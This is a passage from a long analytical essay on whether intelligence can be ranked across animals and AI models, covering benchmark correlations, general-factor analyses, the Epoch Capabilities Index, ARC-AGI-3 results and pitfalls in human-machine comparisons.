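Defenders of comparison across species can accept much of this. The working definition of intelligence concerns what an animal achieves by using information, so it does not require a sharp line between thinking and perceiving. Barton and Barrett allow that very different species can behave intelligently in similar ways. They object only to the assumption that similar processes must produce the behaviour, and a ranking by achievement does not need that assumption.

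A tester also doesn't have to remove the body's influence if it can be held constant. Tracking food uses much the same eyes and limbs whether its movements are visible or hidden, so a lemur that succeeds at one task and fails the other has shown something about how it uses information. The crows that learned to follow hands are a problem for Barton and Barrett, because the researchers did separate a perceptual problem from one of self-control. Even the infant results can support the defenders, since an older child finds the toy whether sitting or standing, with or without weights. By the measure Colombo and Scarf propose, the older child is more intelligent because success depends less on the conditions.

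These replies work best for animals with similar bodies. Deaner and colleagues could compare 24 genera because nearly all primates look at things and pick them up. A chimpanzee and an octopus have much less in common, and a tester who used only tasks that suit both would leave out most of what each does well. A tester who added the other tasks would have to decide how much weight to give skill at searching crevices with eight arms relative to skill at keeping track of rivals in a large group. So there are good grounds for placing chimpanzees above lemurs, but not for placing them above or below octopuses.

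## Whether AI abilities rise together

Researchers can give an AI model hundreds of tests in a day, so they have far more scores for models than for any animal. They can use these scores to check whether models differ mainly along one dimension, as primates seem to, or whether each has its own strengths and weaknesses.

### How well the scores agree

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared every pair of 17 benchmarks by ranking the models tested on both and measuring how well the two rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as a second coding test would. Among animals of one species, the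 average correlation between cognitive tests is only about 0.19.

Factor analyses give similar results. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) report higher shares. The highest comes from a much smaller sample in David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

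| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhu and Krakauer report a first principal component, which explains a somewhat larger share of the variance than a general factor does. But all are well above the 40 to 50% that g typically explains in people.

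Zhu compared the scores with random data of the same shape to check whether chance could explain the pattern. The first component carried as much variation as 9.5 average benchmarks, while random data seldom exceed 1.8. The second carried 0.9, less than the 1.6 that random data can reach. By this test, only one dimension carries more variation than chance would produce.

### Models and benchmarks on one scale

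Epoch AI turns this agreement into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main obstacle is that models rarely take the same tests. New models all score near 100% on old benchmarks, and old models all score near zero on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this with a formula for the score a model should achieve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

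- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. The larger it is, the faster scores climb as capability rises.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model P scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The formula puts P one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model Q has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which puts it one unit above P, so Q should score about 88% on the easy benchmark. If Q then takes a still harder benchmark, models that have taken only that one can be placed on the same scale, even though they share no test with P.

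Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 actual scores. The scores came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks and covered less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A model's single capability number can account for very different results. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index of about 142. It scored 78% on a practice version of an American school mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder.

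The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage leads are meaningless on either scale because they depend on where the zero is. GPT-5 is 15% ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index, but 35% or 46% ahead on the original scale, depending on the version of Claude.

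Epoch AI treats equal gaps on its index as equal gains, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make the index an interval scale, like Celsius. But the equal spacing comes from the shape of the curve in the formula, which Ho and colleagues chose largely because it is simple.

The index also has to weight different abilities. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected for a model with a general index of 160.

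### A second dimension called Claudiness

An index that assumes AI ability has a single dimension cannot prove that assumption, but its prediction errors can reveal other dimensions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than such an index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

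In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across the whole dataset. The first component captured about half of the variation, less than in the other analyses, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video, games and operating a computer. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and mathematics. The "Claudiness" in the title refers to this component, because the five highest-scoring models on it all came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The five lowest all came from OpenAI.

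Burnham offers two explanations for the dominance of the first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

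The difference matters to anyone who uses intelligence to predict control. In the deep world, a government could infer a good deal about how persuasive a model is from its scores in coding and mathematics. In the contingent world, the government could infer little from those scores unless the developer had also worked on persuasion, so it would have to test persuasion directly.

### Whether the general factor is breaking up

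Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around 2023 and has since weakened as laboratories specialised. He divided models into four periods and analysed each period separately on four benchmarks, two of mathematics, one of general knowledge and one of programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
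| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer cautions that the fall from 92% to 64% rests on only four models, too few for a statistical test on four benchmarks. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would typically give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance. He found no statistically significant second factor in any period he could test.

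Krakauer puts more trust in a version of the analysis that adds a fifth benchmark, made up of graduate-level science questions. In that version, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% in the period up to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, with seven models in each period. He takes this as a sign of real divergence, because the models in each period were released so close together that a trend over time would do little to distort the result.

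But the share can fall without any specialisation, because the models have become more alike in general level. Suppose each score is the sum of a general level and a part specific to the test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 1. If general levels have a standard deviation of 3, any two tests correlate at 0.9 and the first component of four tests captures 92.5% of the variation. If the standard deviation of general levels shrinks to 1, the tests correlate at 0.5 and the first component captures 62.5%. These two percentages almost exactly match Krakauer's figures for his peak and his last period. The average score in his sample also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods he trusts most, which left the models less room to differ.

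More recent data show little sign that AI abilities have stopped rising together. Zhu's figure of 79% comes from a leaderboard in July 2026, long after reasoning models had become common. But small components depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed results within SWE-bench Verified and found a second component, with 7.3% of the variation, that separates pre-2025 coding agents from later ones. From the third component onwards, the results changed with the selection of models.

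### Other reasons for the agreement

Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release dates can make AI benchmark scores correlate in the same way. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart, such as GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Two benchmarks that include models from many years will therefore correlate even if the abilities they test are barely related.

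Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero.

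However, it is not clear that researchers should subtract the whole trend over time. Later models are better partly because developers found better methods, and if there were a general ability to improve, we would expect some methods to improve performance on everything. Subtracting the trend also removes some of that ability.

Size presents the same problem. Kearns studied 19 sets of tasks and found that the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of weights in each model. He objects that a factor which mostly stands in for size is not a capability. But a larger network may be more capable at most things, in which case size causes the general factor and is not a reason to dismiss it. The objection is stronger against researchers who treat the factor as a discovery separate from size.

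Other possible causes have less to do with ability. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share strengths and gaps. Laboratories train towards popular benchmarks, and a company with a large budget can raise many scores at once. Many leaderboard entries are also slightly altered copies of a few base models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 entries and warns that treating such copies as independent makes results look more precise than they are. In its data, who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

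Scores on the benchmarks may rise together partly because people chose similar benchmarks. Most use text, and many test mathematics, coding or science. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had taken it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence. But if more such tests gave the same result, much of the general factor would turn out to reflect the choice of benchmarks.

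### What a benchmark adds to the average

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. According to Kearns, scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with scores on history or geography tests. If they fail the second requirement, the scores are not evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from being good at benchmarks in general. Epoch AI's correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them meet both requirements, but not by much.

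Zhu asked whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step use of software measure anything distinct, and found that they did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically reliable, at least with the linear methods that predicted best, but methods that use decision trees favoured the single average. Three factors also did better at predicting the benchmarks unrelated to paid work, so the extra information is not specific to work.

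Hardy and colleagues found a compatible result using data from the older Open LLM Leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best described the answers, and gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another.

A single index therefore summarizes the differences between models well, especially between old and new ones. A model released two years after another will usually lead on nearly every benchmark, so the weight given to each benchmark hardly matters. The weights matter more to a company choosing between two models released in the same month, because much of what the index measures is progress over time, which is the same for both.

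### Why people may not be on the same line

These analyses all compare models with one another. As with the pigeons and rats, a general factor within each group would not show which group is ahead. To put both groups on one scale, researchers would need to know that the same tasks are hard for both.

Haznitrama and colleagues found large differences in AI performance. In one of their tests, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes until they find it. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before. Eleven people playing from memory scored 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with pictures and 0.88 on a hard one. The models received a record of all their earlier moves, so they did not need to remember them, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text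 contained no new information.

The researchers also compared which versions of the tests each player did worst on. The median correlation between two people was 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well, at 0.72 and 0.79, but the other eight models had correlations near zero or negative. All ten models date from 2025, and the two that matched people were the strongest, so newer models may resemble people more in this respect.

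The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index fails when the order of difficulty differs between people and models. On Raven's matrices, one group of people averaged 81% with pictures and another averaged 43% with a text version, while models do better with text. Suppose the models' scores give the text version a difficulty of 0 and the picture version a difficulty of 1, both with a slope of 1. The human score on the text version then implies a capability of about −0.3, and the score on the picture version implies about 2.5. No single position on the models' scale fits both scores. A tester could average the two capabilities, but the result would depend on how many puzzles of each kind the test contained.

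One answer is to add groups of people to the data as extra test-takers and use several axes, as a four-axis version of the index does. That works only for beings that can take the tests. An octopus cannot take any of them, so nobody could put it on the index, even roughly.

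## How the choice of test decides whether people or machines are ahead

In September 2026 researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model one number, to put people and models on the same scales. They had first tried adding groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to the single-number version, in which whoever has the higher number should do better on every benchmark. But most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in the data and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no pair of numbers fits both results. To keep a single number, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

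The new version gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

- g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on questions with four options.
- a₁ to a₄ describe how much the benchmark draws on each ability.
- d is the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose there are only two abilities and no guessing. A person has abilities (3, 0) and a model has (1, 3). A puzzle test draws only on the first ability, a science exam only on the second, and both have a difficulty of 1. The formula then predicts 88% for the person and 50% for the model on the puzzles, but 27% for the person and 88% for the model on the exam.

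The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that draw almost entirely on one of them:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks | About level with skilled non-specialists |
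| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but no recent model had taken the main ones |

Machines' lead in science partly reflects better memory. On a test of hazardous chemistry, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups on the science axis, which suggests that benchmark scores depend more on recall across a whole field than on the ability to do research.

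The human lead on puzzles is less secure. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, so the researchers had to add assumptions to arrive at a single set of axes. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists at everything. The expert scores they list come from science, mathematics, finance and law, not from abstract puzzles, so the experts' high position on the puzzle axis depends a good deal on that assumption. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places. In those four, average people were still ahead of the best models on puzzles, but the models were close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. The data also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on 3 September.

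### How quickly the verdicts change

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's ARC puzzles, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people without instructions solved all 135 games, while the best of four leading models scored 0.37%. The newest models still scored below 1% in May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

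| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. People still appear to be ahead in the standard column, but not in the adapted one.

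The result is different again for paid work, where human professionals still do better than AI agents on most projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as design and video, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

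In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's staff set the standard, and another employer might mark the same work differently. Still, a company choosing between the two models by their index scores would have missed a large difference.

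### Which tasks

Test designers often choose tasks by who fails them. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects, the organisers tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed, and experts then narrowed these down. At launch in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3%.

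The way the questions were chosen almost guaranteed a low score. If a model can answer 80% of the questions experts think of, and the organisers keep only the other 20%, the model will score about zero on the published exam. This filter makes sense for an exam meant to track progress, since questions that every model can already answer can't show improvement. But it made the first scores a poor measure of how much the models knew.

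ARC Prize tests its games on people and keeps only those that people can solve. Someone with other interests could collect questions that models answer correctly and experts get wrong, and people would score zero on that test.

Nearly all benchmarks also fail to test whether the test-taker can figure out what the task is. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. A test with clearly stated questions can't detect this weakness, but a human assistant who had it would soon lose their job in most offices.

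### Which people

The score that counts as "human level" depends on who took the test. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, a computer science student who did not much like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate science questions, well-paid and highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts in the relevant field scored 81%. By the end of August 2026, the best model had reached about 95%.

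A committee is a much stronger opponent than any of its members. In 2025 Epoch AI gave problems from FrontierMath to about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, who worked in teams for four and a half hours with access to the internet. The average team solved 19%. All the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one of them solved. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% and so beat the average team but not the teams combined. (The contest is of historical interest now. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the benchmark's hardest tier.)

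The human figure for Humanity's Last Exam also combines the scores of many experts, who each reach around 90% only in their own field. If the exam had 100 equal subjects and an expert scored 90% in one and 5% in each of the others, the expert's total would be about 6%, which is less than the best model scored on the day the exam came out.

ARC-AGI-3 scores models against a human baseline. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the baseline. A model's score on a level is the baseline player's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline player needed 10 gets 1%. Scores are capped at 100%, so a model gets no credit for needing fewer actions than the baseline player.

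An ordinary person would therefore score well below 100%. If the baseline player finishes a level in 20 actions and a typical player takes 30, the typical player scores (20/30)², or 44%. A score of 70.3% could come from solving every level with about 19% more actions than the second-best of ten people, or from matching that person on 70.3% of the material and failing the rest. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

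The result can even depend on whether models are compared with employees or contractors. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for its staff, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

### Scores as shares of the world's population

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* lists common faults in these human comparisons. Researchers often test a few people who are easy to recruit, give people and models different questions, and leave out the margin of error. The paper's solution is to replace "the average person" or "an expert" with everyone alive. If a share p of the world's population could answer a question correctly, its level of difficulty is

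L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand at level 3. A model that can answer reasoning questions at level 3 and spatial questions at level 1 would have a profile in units people can understand.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate p. They start with questions from school assessments and reasoning tests whose results are public. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Another language model estimates the success rate for the whole world from the question, the success rate in the group that took it, and a description of that group, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and forgetting.

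To check the estimates, the researchers gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who had taken the test. On one set of reasoning questions, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup results. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. So the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on the test with the most variety between countries. The check is also easier than the real task, since each subgroup was part of the group being estimated, and no existing sample includes the whole world.

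The researchers also found that different abilities need different bases. They estimated a base of about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, the amount of material a question requires someone to work through. Level 3 would mean one person in 133 for knowledge but one in 33,000 for volume. For language comprehension the base was close to 1, so supposedly harder questions were not much harder for people.

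Despite these problems, the proposal makes testers say whom they mean by "human", and their answer greatly affects the result. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and several hundred million adults cannot read, so a model can score far above the world average on a written exam and still score below everyone in the office where it is supposed to work.

### Tools and time

The gap between the two columns of ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from the software around the model. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The adapted set-up also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long. The people tested remembered their earlier moves without writing them down, so the adapted set-up matches their conditions more closely.

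The same change put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5. With the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. With OpenAI's own settings, it scored 38.3%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software made for the benchmark.

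Software made for a benchmark can account for much of a model's score. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13% to 95% on the public games without any change to the model. They also reran the games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result, which helped. In an earlier test with Duke University, much of the intelligence on display was the programmers'. With their hand-made software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

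Chollet's rule is good for measuring a model's ability to handle something new, but it is too strict for predicting what will happen in a company or a war, because people there will write whatever software helps.

Time limits can also reverse a result. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared models with more than 60 human experts on seven AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The models produced something useful within minutes but improved it slowly, while people spent the first hours understanding the problem. Today's models can work productively for much longer, so the point at which people overtake them has presumably moved, but a comparison that reports only one time limit still doesn't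 show where it is.

### Cost and energy

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison was not quite even, because only Fable ran at its highest setting, and its score covered 113 tasks while Astra's covered 122. The nine missing tasks hardly affect the ranking, since Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on them than on the rest to close the gap. The setting matters more, because the highest one can multiply the cost for a small gain in score.

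More reasoning can make a test run cheaper. On the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. It finished the games in fewer moves when it reasoned more about each move.

Cost can also make a machine worth using long before it matches people. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a freelance project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking that attempt costs $50. A client who tries the AI first pays $70, plus the professional's fee if the AI fails. At the Remote Labor Index's original success rate of 2.5%, this averages $655, which is more than hiring the professional directly. At 41.3%, it averages $422. At these invented prices, the AI becomes worth trying at a success rate of about 12%, even though the professional would still do better on about seven projects out of eight.

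Whether people or machines use less energy depends on what one counts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT question used about 0.3 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 54 seconds, so the machine uses less energy if a person needs ten minutes to write the same answer. Long agentic tasks can use thousands of times more than a typical question. If training counts, then upbringing should too. By common estimates, training GPT-4 took around 50 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy that nearly 3,000 people use in their bodies in their first 20 years, but hundreds of millions of people then used that one model.

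### Average or worst performance

Most benchmarks report an average, which is the wrong figure for anyone who needs a system to be right every time. In November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions with text or images. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the exam measures whether models solve such tasks, and slight variations on them, every time. Leading models have improved a lot on it in six months.

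A model's average score can be much higher than the share of questions it answers correctly on every attempt. On a test of financial analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A bank would want to know which, because repeating a question exposes occasional errors but not those the model makes every time.

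In some kinds of work only the best attempt counts. A mathematician can ask a model for a hundred proofs and throw away the 99 that fail, as long as a computer can check them. A hospital can't discard wrong drug doses after giving them to patients, so it needs consistent answers. People are unreliable too, but testers seldom ask human volunteers the same easy question five times, so published comparisons tend to measure how consistent machines are and assume how consistent people are.

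### Performance and competence

All of this makes it hard to infer an ability from a score. The psychologist Chaz Firestone addressed this problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The contextual variables that psychologists worry about in animal tests likewise make performance differ from competence.

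Firestone suggests putting people and machines under more similar constraints before comparing them. One way is to give the machine some of the biological limits people have. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed image classifiers pictures through a simulation of the human eye, which sees sharply only in the centre, and altered the pictures to fool the classifiers. The altered pictures also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

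A test can also put people under the same limits as the machine. A classifier has to pick one of its labels even for a picture that looks like television static, and critics laughed when classifiers called such pictures robins or cheetahs. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people the same kinds of pictures and asked them to guess which label the machine had chosen, and people did far better than chance. Part of the difference between people and machines had come from allowing only people to say that a picture showed nothing.

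A third remedy is to give each side the version of the task that suits it. For example, GPT-5 did much better on the hidden-token game when it received a description in words as well as pictures.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models tend to treat every failure as a lack of competence, which they call a form of anthropocentric bias. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that models did worse than people at grammar in sentences with one clause nested inside another. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, large models did at least as well as the people.

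The other mistake is to dismiss a machine's success because it didn't work the way a person would. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and found that it used sines and cosines. Children don't add this way, but the method gives the right answer for sums that were not in the training data, so it seems to count as knowing how to add.

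People can go too far in excusing failures on tests, as happened with Macphail's pigeons. A reasonable rule is to credit a machine with a competence only after someone has found conditions in which it succeeds on new cases, and to report how special those conditions were. In practice, the conditions often matter more than the competence, because a customer who has to find the right prompt first may not benefit.

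### What one strange mistake shows

In 2024 many people discovered that leading chatbots miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and some took this as proof that the programs had no intelligence. Language models receive text in chunks, often whole words or large parts of words, so they don't get the individual letters as input. Models that spelled the word out first, or wrote a short program to count, usually got it right. The mistake showed a weakness with letters, but it was almost no evidence of how well the models could do chemistry.

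A mistake is stronger evidence of a weak system the more often weak systems make it compared with strong ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 healthy adults would mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle in good light, but one in 20 people with a serious disorder of perception would. Making this mistake multiplies the odds that someone has the disorder by 500. Now suppose that the best image classifiers make such errors on 3% of specially altered pictures and poor ones on 5%. The same mistake then multiplies the odds that a classifier is poor, rather than one of the best, by less than two.

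Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which are equally weak evidence of low general intelligence. In the best-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. Anyone can check the lengths with a ruler, yet the lines still look unequal to people who know about the illusion. Reasoning has similar illusions. Told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many students at leading universities say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5.

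The comparison has limits, because people know that illusions exist and can measure with a ruler when accuracy matters, whereas chatbots often give wrong answers with full confidence. Illusions are also hard to create on purpose in ordinary surroundings, but an attacker can search automatically for inputs that fool a particular model and then use them on every copy of it. Both differences bear on a model's reliability and its awareness of its own limits, which belong in an ability profile.

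A single genuine failure refutes the claim that a machine dominates people, in the sense of being at least as good at everything, if people are better at that one ability. In many arguments about odd mistakes, one side attacks this claim while the other defends a different one, that the machine has high general ability.

### Whether high scores mislead

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that benchmarks give a much too flattering picture of AI. In June 2026, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she described an uneven landscape in which a system does brilliantly on one problem and fails on another that looks nearly the same. She gives several reasons why a high score may not carry over to the world:

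- The model may have seen the answers. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.
- Accuracy does not show whether a model can handle small changes. One school problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44, then 58, then twice the first number. Researchers at Apple added that five of the last batch were a bit smaller than average, which makes no difference to the answer of 190. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.
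- The model may be right for the wrong reason. A network that was good at spotting skin cancer had learned to look for rulers, because doctors often place one beside a lesion that worries them.
- Tests for people assume a human test-taker. A bar exam predicts something about a law graduate partly because the graduate has not memorised thousands of books.

She adds that jobs are not lists of separate tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists.

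Mitchell also writes that having one skill predicts having similar skills in people but not in AI. This is too strong as a general claim, because a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on others very well. Both observations can be true, since benchmark averages hide how unevenly a model performs on individual questions.

Her other points have held up better, even for tests designed to avoid these problems. ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret so that models can't memorise them, but developers can still train on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format became public. Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC Prize's games, but only tied with two other models on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When a game combined rules in an unfamiliar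 way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

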